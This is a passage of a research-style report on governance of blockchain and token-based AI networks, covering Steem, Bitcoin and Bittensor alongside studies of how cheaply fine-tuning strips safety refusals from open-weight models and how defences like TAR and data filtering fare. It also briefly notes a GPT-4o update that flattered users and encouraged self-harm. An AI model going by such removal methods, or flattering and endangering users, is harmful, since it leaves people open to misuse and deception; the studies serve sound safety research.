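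*Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* measures how widely the two networks shared power by finding the smallest number of voters who together accounted for half of the blocks. That number fell from 49 to 2 around the day of the takeover and recovered to about 14 during the resistance. After the split, it was 5 on Steem and 29 on Hive. Users who left for Hive therefore escaped Sun's control, but power there was less widely shared than it had been on Steem before the takeover.

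Hive didn't keep its value either. A few weeks after the split, it was worth $234 million, three times as much as Steem. On 4 August 2026, its market value was $19.82 million (Ryder, 2026, *Hive (HIVE) Reaches Self Reported Market Capitalization of $19.82 Million*). Many small tokens have lost most of their value since 2020, so the decline isn't good evidence that the split was a mistake.

### Bitcoin, 2026: the fork that stalled

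The fourth dispute was about what people may store on Bitcoin's blockchain. BIP 110, a formal proposal to change Bitcoin, would have temporarily limited the non-financial data a transaction can carry. Faridi (2026) reports in *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal* that supporters regarded much of this data as spam, particularly "inscriptions", which attach images or text to transactions.

BIP 110 was a soft fork, meaning it only tightened the rules, so blocks that obeyed the new limits were still valid under the old software. If most miners enforce a soft fork, everybody ends up following it, even people who never upgrade. If only a few do, their software rejects the majority's blocks and they end up on a separate chain. This happened to BIP 110's supporters in August 2026, and their chain stalled.

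A small chain can stall because Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of mining only once every 2,016 blocks, about every two weeks at normal speed. If 1 percent of miners left, they would produce a block about every 17 hours and might wait nearly four years for the first adjustment. Bitcoin Cash avoided this in 2017 with an extra rule that quickly lowered the difficulty when blocks came slowly.

By 20 August, supporters of BIP 110 were planning to revive their chain. Faridi warns that the chain lacked replay protection. Without that protection, a payment signed on one chain may also be valid on the other, and anybody can copy it across. A user who spends a nearly worthless coin on the minority chain could also lose a real bitcoin.

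Luke Dashjr, a veteran developer who backed the restrictions, also lost his position as an editor of Bitcoin's improvement proposals. Editors number and publish proposals but can't make anybody run the software, so he could not have used the position to impose BIP 110. Removing him also could not stop the proposal's supporters from running their own chain.

### How one version comes to count as official

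A chain could change its rules and still become the official version. Ethereum's name went to the chain that broke the founding promise. Bitcoin's name twice stayed with the chain that did not adopt the proposed change. On Steem, the usual signs of an official version conflicted. Sun had the name and the website, but for a time traders valued the departing users' copy far more highly.

Formal votes decided the outcome only where software carried them out. Within minutes, Steem's election changed who ran the network, regardless of what most users thought. Ethereum's poll set a default that anyone could override. The poll probably helped the fork, but the foundation's engineers were already building it, and ethpool's decision suggests that some miners cared more about what other pools did than about the vote. Bitcoin's closest equivalent to a vote, the mining companies' agreement, failed.

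Exchanges influenced these splits. Poloniex gave Ethereum Classic a market, and other exchanges decided which chain to list as Bitcoin. On Steem, exchanges used their customers' tokens to vote for one side, then helped distribute the other side's tokens. Customers had little say, because an exchange that holds someone's coins also decides whether to hand over the copies created by a split.

Developers and applications mattered most when they moved together. The Ethereum Foundation could cite applications that had already chosen its chain. On Steem, Steemit's senior blockchain developer and head of communications resigned after the takeover, and the makers of a popular wallet withdrew it from Apple's app store. But Steemit's owner kept the site most readers used, and used it to hide the alternative.

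Owning the name helps in the same way. Nobody owned the name Bitcoin in a way that let them settle the dispute, so exchanges and users settled it by habit. Sun had bought the company behind Steemit, and the people who left had to explain what Hive was. A copy can still run under another name if a trademark keeps it from using the familiar one.

### What a split would preserve in an AI network

Suppose an investor takes control of an AI network and lifts its ban on surveillance. Users who saved the old weights can do what Hive's founders did and carry on under another name, with the ban intact. To keep many users, they would probably need one or two large hosting services to join them.

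Now suppose the network keeps the ban and a minority wants it gone. They can copy the weights too, train the ban out and leave, just as the supporters of larger blocks left Bitcoin. The majority can refuse to follow them but can't stop them. A split therefore protects users who want to drop a commitment as much as those who want to keep it for themselves. The people a surveillance model would watch gain nothing from the freedom of the ban's supporters to leave, because its opponents can leave too.

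Ethereum Classic suggests that a model would be hard to correct after its release. The majority took the stolen coins back on its own chain, but the theft stood on Ethereum Classic. Similarly, if a network found that its model could help design a weapon and published a safer version, anyone with the earlier weights could keep using them. Unlike BIP 110's supporters, they would not need miners to do so.

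People who leave an AI network would be less able to exclude a captor than Hive's users were. A token is an entry in a record that other people have to recognise, and Hive's users declined to recognise Sun's. A new AI network could deny a captor votes in the same way, but if it published its weights, the captor could still download them.

Staking would put people who want to leave at risk, as it did on Steem. A long lock-up makes it riskier to buy votes for a quick attack, but it also leaves dissenters' money exposed for months to whoever has taken control. To make leaving practical, a network could allow quick withdrawals after a disputed change, but attackers could then withdraw quickly too.

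Steem's users could organise within a day because 20 unfamiliar names appeared at the top of a public list. If someone took control of a model and retrained it under the same name, users would have no such signal to leave.

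## Controlled experiments: how well trained values survive further training

Anyone who wants to lift an AI network's surveillance ban, whether by winning a vote or by leaving with a copy of the model, eventually has to change the model's behavior. If that were slow and expensive, the weights would protect the ban even after the charter had failed to. Since 2023, researchers have measured the cost of such changes, mostly on models trained to refuse harmful requests. Their results apply fairly directly to a surveillance ban, which a trained model follows by refusing certain requests. They apply less directly to loyalty or compassion, which far fewer experiments have tested.

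The same billions of weights produce a model's grammar, its knowledge of chemistry and the values behind its refusals. Further training adjusts these weights to fit whatever examples the new trainer supplies. A developer who publishes the weights can't keep any of them fixed, because whoever downloads them also chooses the training program.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can therefore hope to raise a model's tamper resistance (how much further training its safeguards survive) until unwanted changes are too much trouble for most people, but they can't rule such changes out.

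### The price of a change

For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) paid less than 20 cents to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The developers of such models had used thousands or millions of examples to make them safe. After the additional training, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that the ten examples didn't cover. OpenAI had never released the model's weights. A company that keeps its weights private can therefore still lose control of the values in a customer's version if it lets customers retrain the model.

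The same researchers retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on popular public datasets that contained nothing harmful. This also weakened the refusals, though less. They give the example of a business that turns a safe model into a tutor for high school students, trusts the original developer's safety work, and doesn't notice that its own training has undone part of it.

Larger models cost more to retrain, but not much more. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) mentions a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using 2024 technology. The larger Dobby is the same size. In the earlier example, the outsider who lifted the surveillance ban by vote lost about $5 million buying and reselling tokens, whereas lifting it in a private copy might cost a few hundred dollars.

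Researchers soon tried to make trained refusals harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training and teaches the model to keep refusing after them. Its developers described it as the first method to withstand their rigorous testing. Qi and several co-authors then examined how durable such protections were in a 2024 follow-up. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the follow-up and a later study both found that TAR resisted retraining poorly. It also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

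One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues take from earlier research, is that fine-tuning seldom changes what a model can do. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. A model trained to refuse a question can still be capable of answering it, and a little more training may be enough to make it do so.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to build models that had never learned the unwanted answers, so that further training would have none to restore. Before training began, they removed documents about knowledge related to biological weapons. A program searched every document for suspicious terms. The stricter version discarded any document that contained at least two of them, which removed between 8 and 9 percent of the collection, including a good deal of harmless science. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed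 some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion text tokens (word fragments, not governance tokens). For comparison, it trained the same kind of model on unfiltered data and applied two of the strongest existing safeguards to some copies of that model. One was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The other combined circuit breaking with training against artificial disturbances inside the model.

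The researchers measured the result with a public set of questions, on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for real weapons information. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one and about as well on everything else.

Next, the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text in 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. This took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtering held up throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after training. The difference was even clearer when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working even though the retraining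 was not meant to defeat it.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and that anybody equipped to run 100 steps of training can run a few thousand more for little money. They expect the real obstacle to be obtaining the training material. The documents and questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

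They also found that a filtered model can use dangerous information when it appears in the prompt or the model has a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this and worked well alongside filtering, but no combination held up when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied documents. The experiments used small models that had not been trained to hold a conversation, and tested them mostly with multiple-choice questions. A better attack than theirs might have succeeded. Casper and colleagues add that another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so the result may depend on how carefully a developer filters.

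### Why ignorance cannot protect a loyalty

*Deep Ignorance* is the best evidence so far that a property of an open-weight model can survive determined retraining. But that property is the lack of a capability, which is different from most of what people mean by an AI's values.

O'Brien and colleagues make this distinction too. They suspect that filtering works for knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. They don't expect it to work for propensities, such as rudeness, willingness to help with harmful requests, or "aligning with a particular set of principles". A model can show these without knowing any particular fact. To check, they examined models that another group had trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and found that these were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. In some earlier tests, models filtered this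 way were easier to trick, possibly because a model has to recognise bad behaviour in order to avoid it. The explanation is still a hypothesis, though Casper and colleagues read the published results the same way.

A network would struggle to protect its surveillance ban by leaving knowledge out of its model, because a model that can describe a photograph, search a spreadsheet and write a short program can already do much of the work of watching people. Leaving out knowledge works better for a subject like virus culture, which a model that has never read about it can't explain after ten examples. The network could leave out face matching, which might protect part of the ban, but then the model couldn't sort anyone's family pictures. Leaving out everything else that helps with surveillance would remove most of the model's usefulness.

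A loyalty is even harder to make permanent by filtering training data. To do this for Dobby's enthusiasm for cryptocurrency, Sentient would have had to remove every criticism of cryptocurrency from the data, and a critic could put the criticism back in an afternoon because it is free and plentiful. Sentient also couldn't filter the data, because Dobby is built on Llama and Meta chose Llama's training data. Only an organisation that trains a model from scratch can filter what the model learns, and few communities can afford to do that.

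### Values that fade without an attacker

Adding material early in training might protect a value even if leaving material out doesn't. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested how well a value added before the final stages of training survives them. They work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that studies how to give models compassionate values. They started with a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that had received extra training on 3,000 artificial texts about compassion for animals. Another AI model then scored its answers to 30 English questions about the treatment of animals.

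The model's score fell from 60.2 to 35.7 percent after training on up to 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions, summarising and brainstorming. After the same amount of training on programming problems, it scored 65.2 percent, which is not a statistically significant change from the original score. The difference also appeared on questions in other languages, although all the later training was in English. There, the score fell from 38.6 to 22.9 percent after helpfulness training and rose to 48.6 percent after programming training.

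A likely reason is that programming has little in common with moral questions, while general conversation draws on the same parts of the model as its values. The experiment is small, however, with one modest model, one AI judge and few questions. The model trained on helpfulness may also have learned to write plainer answers that don't mention animals, which would lower its score without changing what it would do in a case that mattered.

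Seawell and colleagues also describe a more hopeful result by Tice and co-authors, who included texts about well-behaved AI in a model's original training data. Misaligned answers fell from 45 percent to 9 percent, but later training weakened this effect too.

These experiments are more relevant to a network's official version than the attacks are, because nobody was trying to remove the model's values, and a network that keeps improving its model will keep retraining it. Token holders could vote for an update described only as making the model more helpful, and the update could weaken the surveillance ban even though nobody had proposed that. Under the definition of a secure commitment, this would defeat the rule's purpose even though everybody had followed the procedure. Testing the old values after every update would catch some of these losses, but only if the network had written the tests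 and was willing to reject a popular update that failed them.

### What developers report and what outsiders find

Until recently, defences were nearly impossible to compare because the developers of each one chose their own attacks, safety test and measure of whether the model was still useful. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) standardised all three in *TamperBench*. They subjected every model to nine kinds of tampering, two of which were retraining on harmless data. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering, as a persistent attacker would, then scored how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1.

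They counted a setting only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Some models that failed this condition seemed very dangerous on the safety test but had lost nearly all their knowledge. One fell from 59 to 18 percent on the knowledge test and would be little help to a criminal.

The main comparison covered 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. All 21 reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, and the ordinary 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Size didn't help either. In a smaller trial, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

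TAR did best among the hardened models, with a worst score 0.12 below that of the unprotected Llama. But the hardening had lowered its score on the knowledge test even before any attack, to about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from incorrect answers. A network that protected its surveillance ban this way would have a worse model than its rivals, and most users would probably go elsewhere.

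Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. They adjusted the settings of two defences to strengthen them, which helped against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps with mostly harmless data. In the best case, the score after this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of those two defences. Existing defences may therefore be worth having against careless or half-hearted retraining, which is probably the most common kind.

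The results help explain why published claims about how long defences last differ so much. Hossain and colleagues cite an observation by Casper and colleagues that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best methods last several hundred. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because developers tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defence, while outsiders try whatever works. The companies that audited DAOs similarly missed attacks that relied on buying votes, because they were checking the code.

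In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that two prominent defences against retraining are also vulnerable to simpler, less resource-intensive attacks.

The figure of 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from developers, so it calls for some caution. *TamperBench* neither confirms nor contradicts it, because Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing, not whether they lack the knowledge to comply. They also didn't test loyalty, political outlook or concern for animals, and nobody has shown that these are as easy to remove as a refusal. But Sentient changed Llama's outlook on cryptocurrency by fine-tuning, and the compassion in the experiment by Seawell and colleagues faded under training that wasn't directed at it.

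For a network's official version, this means that the weights offer almost no protection once an attacker has won the vote. In a16z crypto's calculation of when an attack is profitable, retraining the model would be one of the attacker's expenses after the vote, but at a few hundred dollars it would hardly change the result. The protection therefore has to come from the delays, vetoes and thresholds around the vote.

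### Altered models in public use

Outside the laboratory, people have already published thousands of models with such changes on Hugging Face. Four counts indicate the scale. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces which models descended from known examples or shared their training data. Sokhansanj searched model names, tags and descriptions for telltale words. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) combines a similar search with sorting by an AI model. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives NPR's count for one popular type of alteration.

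| Count | Date | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Model pages with words that suggest altered safeguards or role-play | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Models that somebody altered on purpose, with repackaged copies counted separately | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |
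| WYSU | May 2026 | Models altered by one popular method | Over 6,000 |

The figures can't be added together or read as a trend, because they overlap and are based on different definitions of an altered model. 10a Labs also didn't check its AI classifier against human judgement. The growth within each count is more informative. In 2024 there were about 600 models of the type NPR looked at. In 10a Labs' data, people published about 89 newly altered originals a month until a tool that automated the work appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

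The labels are mostly accurate, at least in the sample Sokhansanj tested. He gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and, for comparison, to five ordinary ones. The altered models complied 80.0 percent of the time and the ordinary ones 19.2 percent. The developers' original commitments were therefore imperfect, and the alterations had removed most of them.

These commitments are plainly no longer exclusive. For the main open-weight families, anyone who wants a version that refuses much less can download one without doing any training. Developers and hosting sites cannot reverse this. After 10a Labs collected its data, one account that had published 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but other copies continued to circulate. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss. When users found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter them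 and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for everybody. It cannot do that for gpt-oss, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

The evidence is better for the developers on whether the commitments are still prevalent. By September 2025, people had downloaded the altered models in Sokhansanj's collection about 43.1 million times in total, while a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. The collection was also a tiny part of Hugging Face, which hosted over 2 million models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models running on other companies' computers, Sokhansanj found one altered model among 529.

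This isn't because people avoid retrained models in general. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models made by fine-tuning others account for about 21 percent of downloads on Hugging Face. People usually retrain models for a language, a profession or a style of writing, and the download figures suggest that most people don't seek out models with their refusals removed. Some people may still have weakened a model's refusals by accident, as Qi and colleagues' experiments suggest, and none of the four counts would include a model whose maker never noticed.

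Downloads are a rough guide to use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that automated programs inflate the totals, while a host with thousands of customers may count only once. Totals also depend on which models are counted. Lin and colleagues' collection included Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with over 19 million downloads that had no safeguards to remove.

Some altered models reach people who have never heard of Hugging Face. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects built to use them, and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve either good or bad purposes. Lin and colleagues mention one paid chat service based on such models that reportedly had over 14,000 active users, which is very small compared with the main chatbots.

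A community that publishes its model can therefore reasonably hope that most users will keep the official values if the official version is easy to find and good enough. This depends on convenience and on most people not minding the model's values. Penalties might also discourage hosts from retraining the model, but they wouldn't deter someone who runs a copy at home.

### Undoing values for good reasons

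Users sometimes do mind, and they can be right. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. R1 reasoned about as well as the leading American models at a much lower cost, but it refused to answer or followed the official line on subjects the Chinese government treats as sensitive. Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1 in its products, but eWeek quotes its team as saying it could not do so "without first mitigating its bias and censorship".

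Perplexity retrained the model and published the new weights as R1 1776. Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, describes a test of over 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human reviewers and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. The company reports that R1 1776 now deals with these subjects and has kept its ability in mathematics and reasoning. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* calls the censorship the original model's main limitation.

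Technically, this was the same kind of act as removing a refusal to help with a crime. Perplexity disagreed with part of a value specification that somebody else had chosen, and changed the weights without asking. DeepSeek's official version didn't change, so its commitment was still secure but no longer exclusive. R1 1776 still had values, because Perplexity replaced DeepSeek's idea of an unbiased answer with its own. Perplexity also wrote the test that the model passed. Most people outside the Chinese government would probably still consider the change an improvement.

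The developer of the tool that automated the removal of refusals makes a broader version of this argument. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what AI may say, and that existing power structures will last forever if only the powerful have unrestricted models. The same report mentions that police might use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks, and that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. A person can accept the argument about R1 and still want some refusals to be permanent.

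A tamper-resistance technique strong enough to preserve a surveillance ban through 10,000 steps of retraining could also have preserved DeepSeek's censorship. The approach in *Deep Ignorance* might even suit censors, since a government could order developers to leave accounts of a massacre out of the training data, and the model would then have nothing to reveal. However, that gap would be much easier to fill than a gap in virology, because any good library outside the country has the missing history and a user can paste a page of it into the prompt.

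## Who controls Bittensor, the largest token-based AI network

Because retraining costs so little, the safety of the values in a network's official model depends on the procedure for changing them. Bittensor has thousands of participating wallets, but in 2026 one foundation could use its three keys to change the network's rules. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, co-founded Bittensor in 2019, according to Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026).

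### How scores become pay

Bittensor pays for AI work in its own currency, TAO. In March 2026 one TAO traded at about $345 and the whole supply was worth $3.4 billion, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Most of the pay comes from newly created tokens, not from customers. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) puts the network's revenue at a little over $17 million a year and the new tokens at hundreds of millions of dollars. The network first halved its rate of TAO creation in December 2025, and Weiss (2025) expects the next halving in late 2029.

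Bittensor divides its work among 128 subnets, each devoted to one task, such as language modelling, image generation or protein folding. A subnet has up to 256 participants. Miners do the task, validators score their work, and an owner sets its rules. The standard split gives 41 percent of a subnet's new tokens to miners, 41 percent to validators and 18 percent to the owner. Since February 2025 each subnet has also had its own token, called alpha, which people buy with TAO.

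Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe how scores become pay. Every 360 blocks, a little over an hour, the blockchain collects the validators' scores and runs a calculation called Yuma Consensus:

1. For each miner, it takes the median of the validators' scores, counting each validator in proportion to its stake.
2. It cuts back scores that stray too far from this median.
3. It pays miners in proportion to the scores that remain.
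4. It pays validators more if their scores have stayed close to the median over time.

Suppose validators with 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake score a miner at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The stake-weighted median is 0.3, so the 0.9 counts only as 0.3. This calculation is meant to withstand collusion among validators who together hold less than half the stake. A validator with more than half sets every median alone, and the others lose money when they disagree with it, even if they are right.

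### The scoring rule as a value specification

Subnet 3 shows how much depends on a scoring rule. Until April 2026 it was called Templar, and the company Covenant AI used it to train language models jointly over the internet. Its best-known result was Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained across more than 70 separate computers.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) explains the scoring system, Gauntlet. In each round, a miner trains on an assigned portion of text and submits an adjustment to the model's weights. A validator measures how badly the model predicts a small sample of text, applies the adjustment and measures again. The improvement is the main part of the miner's score. If the adjustment helps more with random text than with the assigned text, the miner gets a negative score, because they may have copied somebody else's work. The validator then selects the contributions that go into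 the shared model. In a smaller run, described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), the 15 best contributions went into the model in each of 20,000 rounds.

Gauntlet doesn't measure honesty, refusals or harm. Any values the model picked up in this training came from the text somebody chose for it. In the smaller run, that text was FineWebEdu, a public dataset.

A subnet could write a surveillance ban into its scoring rule. Validators would send surveillance requests to each miner's model and pay more for refusals. Anyone who later dropped those requests from the test would remove the miners' reason to refuse them.

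The owner writes the rule, but it runs outside the blockchain, which records validators' scores without checking how validators calculated them. Validators can therefore ignore the rule, but they earn less if those with most of the stake follow it. Miners can ignore it too, but then they earn nothing. In practice, the validators with most of the stake determine which rule is in force.

In many subnets the rule pays miners almost nothing. Gaspar reports that on 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 percent of their miners' pay instead of distributing it. (He works for the trading firm FalconX and owns a company that supplies data on subnets, so he gains if interest in Bittensor grows.) A formula introduced in November 2025 gave more new tokens to subnets whose own tokens people were buying. Miners often sell what they earn, so a subnet could receive more new tokens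 by paying them nothing.

That formula is a second reward rule, above those of the individual subnets, and the network has changed it repeatedly. Before February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided each subnet's share of new tokens. The share then depended on the price of the subnet's token and, from November, on net purchases of it. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that the network returned to prices in July 2026 and added a penalty for destroying miners' pay. When all 128 places are full and a new subnet registers, the network removes the subnet with the lowest average token price, unless it is less than four months old. A subnet that paid for careful refusals would therefore also have to keep investors interested in its token.

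### Three keys

TAO holders have no vote on the formula or any other part of the protocol. According to *Governance*, a guide in Bittensor's documentation, the network had no on-chain voting as of mid-2026. Changes go through an administrator command called sudo, controlled by the Triumvirate, a multisig of three Opentensor Foundation keys. The network used to have a senate, in which the 12 validators with the most stake were supposed to vote on proposals, but the developers have removed its code.

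The keyholders do face a technical check. An upgrade notice from late August, RaoFoundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)*, requires two approvals, one from the automated system that builds the software and one from the Triumvirate. Anyone can also build the program from the published code and compare it byte for byte with the version awaiting signature. This makes it hard to slip in a secret change, but it doesn't give anyone outside the foundation a say in whether an upgrade goes ahead. Many DAOs also use a multisig to carry out decisions, but their token holders vote first.

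In May 2026 Steeves promised on-chain governance for that summer, after which the foundation would dissolve. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported the promise, under the name Steeves uses online. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a system with two stages:

1. One of at most 20 approved proposers submits a change. The three members of the Triumvirate have seven days to vote, and two must agree.
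2. At most 32 reviewers can then object. Sixteen seats go to wallets with large stakes and 16 to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices, and the network reassigns them every 60 days.

The review lasts 24 hours, or up to 48 if objections accumulate. Support from 75 percent of the reviewers puts the change into effect at once, and objections from 51 percent cancel it. Otherwise it takes effect when the time runs out. With all 32 seats filled, 17 reviewers must object within two days to cancel a change. If 16 object and the other 16 don't vote, the change takes effect.

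Counting silence as consent avoids the deadlock that EOS ran into, but it favors whoever proposes changes when reviewers aren't paying attention. The attackers of BonkDAO and Synthetify went almost unopposed for six or seven days, and Bittensor's reviewers would have two days at most to respond. However, those reviewers would be a small group with a lot of money at stake, so they might watch more closely.

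The plan guards better against sudden purchases. A wallet needs about 30 days of recorded stake to qualify for a reviewer's seat, so a flash loan like the one used against Beanstalk would be useless. A subnet must be at least 180 days old for its owner to qualify for a seat.

The Triumvirate would keep a good deal of power, because the reviewers could block changes but not propose them. Replacing a keyholder would be a change that needs two of the three keyholders' votes. The second stage would not restrain the Triumvirate until reviewers fill the seats.

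The network does not appear to have adopted the plan. It was still in development in early August, and the late-August upgrade still needed the Triumvirate's signatures. In November, Bittensor's *Releases* listed upgrades from July onward, including several planned ones, but no governance system.

### Who holds the stake

Even if stake decided everything in Bittensor, a small group might still control it. Lui and Sun collected 6,664,830 daily wallet records from all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake. The richest 1 percent held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, under 1 percent of wallets together held a majority of the stake, which would let them set the median for every score.

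Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they have an interest in showing a rival's weaknesses. Their headline figure also somewhat overstates concentration because it includes miners, who outnumbered validators by almost three to one and whose job is to supply work, not to hold stake. Among validators alone, the top 1 percent held about 66 percent in the median subnet. Many people also delegate their tokens to a validator, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is, but doesn't exaggerate the concentration of control over the scores. The study could also understate concentration, because one person can own several wallets and it would count them separately.

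They also found that pay followed stake more closely than performance. For validators, the correlation between stake and pay was between 0.80 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For miners, the correlation between pay and a measure of how far validators trusted their work was only 0.10 to 0.30. Miners' pay may partly determine their stake, since miners who earn a lot can afford to hold more. But if good work barely affects a miner's pay, the scoring rule is a weak way to specify an AI's values.

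The data end on 12 February 2025, the day before the network introduced subnet tokens, and Lui and Sun expected that redesign to change the distribution of power. Holdings still appear to be concentrated. In May 2026, the largest 20 to 50 holders owned most of the tokens in many subnets, according to Gaspar. About half of all TAO was staked in root, a general pool not tied to any one subnet, where the exchange Kraken was the second-largest validator. Kraken might therefore qualify for a reviewer's seat under the planned system partly because of its customers' tokens, much as exchanges voted with their customers' tokens on Steem.

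### Covenant AI leaves

On 9 April 2026, a month after finishing Covenant-72B, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, where it ran three of the 15 most valuable subnets. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, who called the promise that nobody controlled Bittensor "a lie". Dare wrote that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate and deployed changes whenever he chose.

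Dare accused Steeves of stopping the flow of new tokens to Covenant's subnets, taking away the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, retiring its subnet infrastructure without consulting anyone, and selling tokens conspicuously during disagreements to pressure the company.

Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend emissions of new tokens. He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all of the miners' pay, and that the sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he considered honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the charge about infrastructure meant. He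 didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

Both men could be partly right about the new tokens. Under the formula in force that spring, a subnet received fewer new tokens when people sold its own token. A large holder could reduce a subnet's income by selling, and Steeves acknowledged that his sales had this effect, as anyone's would. The next month, developers added an operation that lets the protocol cut off new tokens to particular subnets, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s New Inference Layer Landed this Week*. The Triumvirate presumably controls this operation, since the planned votes don't exist yet.

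The evidence about who directs the Triumvirate is disputed. Tao Papers, a website that appeared on the day of Dare's letter, analysed blockchain records. According to Yellow, it claimed that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from computers controlled by Steeves, and that the other keyholders added their signatures within minutes. The site's launch date suggests that somebody prepared it to support Covenant. It is also normal for one developer to prepare most of a young project's upgrades, and the signers may have discussed them in private. But even if Steeves had no influence over the other keyholders, three people at one foundation would still control the protocol.

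Other subnet owners mostly took Steeves's side. Will Squires, co-founder of Macrocosmos, which runs three subnets, wrote that Steeves had funded Templar, written its first scoring rule and hired its first staff. The owners seem to have had a commercial reason to take a side, because their own tokens were likely to suffer if investors lost confidence in Bittensor. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement and to about $262 by the next day. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* argues instead that they had every commercial incentive to stay neutral.

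Gaspar mentions a finding that AI wrote all of Covenant's letter, which he thinks could cast doubt on Covenant's motives. Who wrote the letter doesn't affect who holds the keys.

### What Covenant could take with it

Yellow reports that Covenant sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, when it left. It had also sold all its subnet tokens, and their prices fell by as much as 40 percent almost immediately. Other investors in its subnets bore much of that loss.

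Covenant had published the weights of Covenant-72B under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and change them. Its departure therefore didn't alter the model, and Covenant and everyone else could keep using it.

The miners were harder to move. Many may be anonymous, and Gaspar expects a departing team to have trouble bringing them along. The team would also need another way to pay them, since Bittensor's new tokens stay on Bittensor. Some people who had worked on Templar's training later moved to a different network, according to *OAPN #3*, a broadcast by OpenAgents, the organisation they joined.

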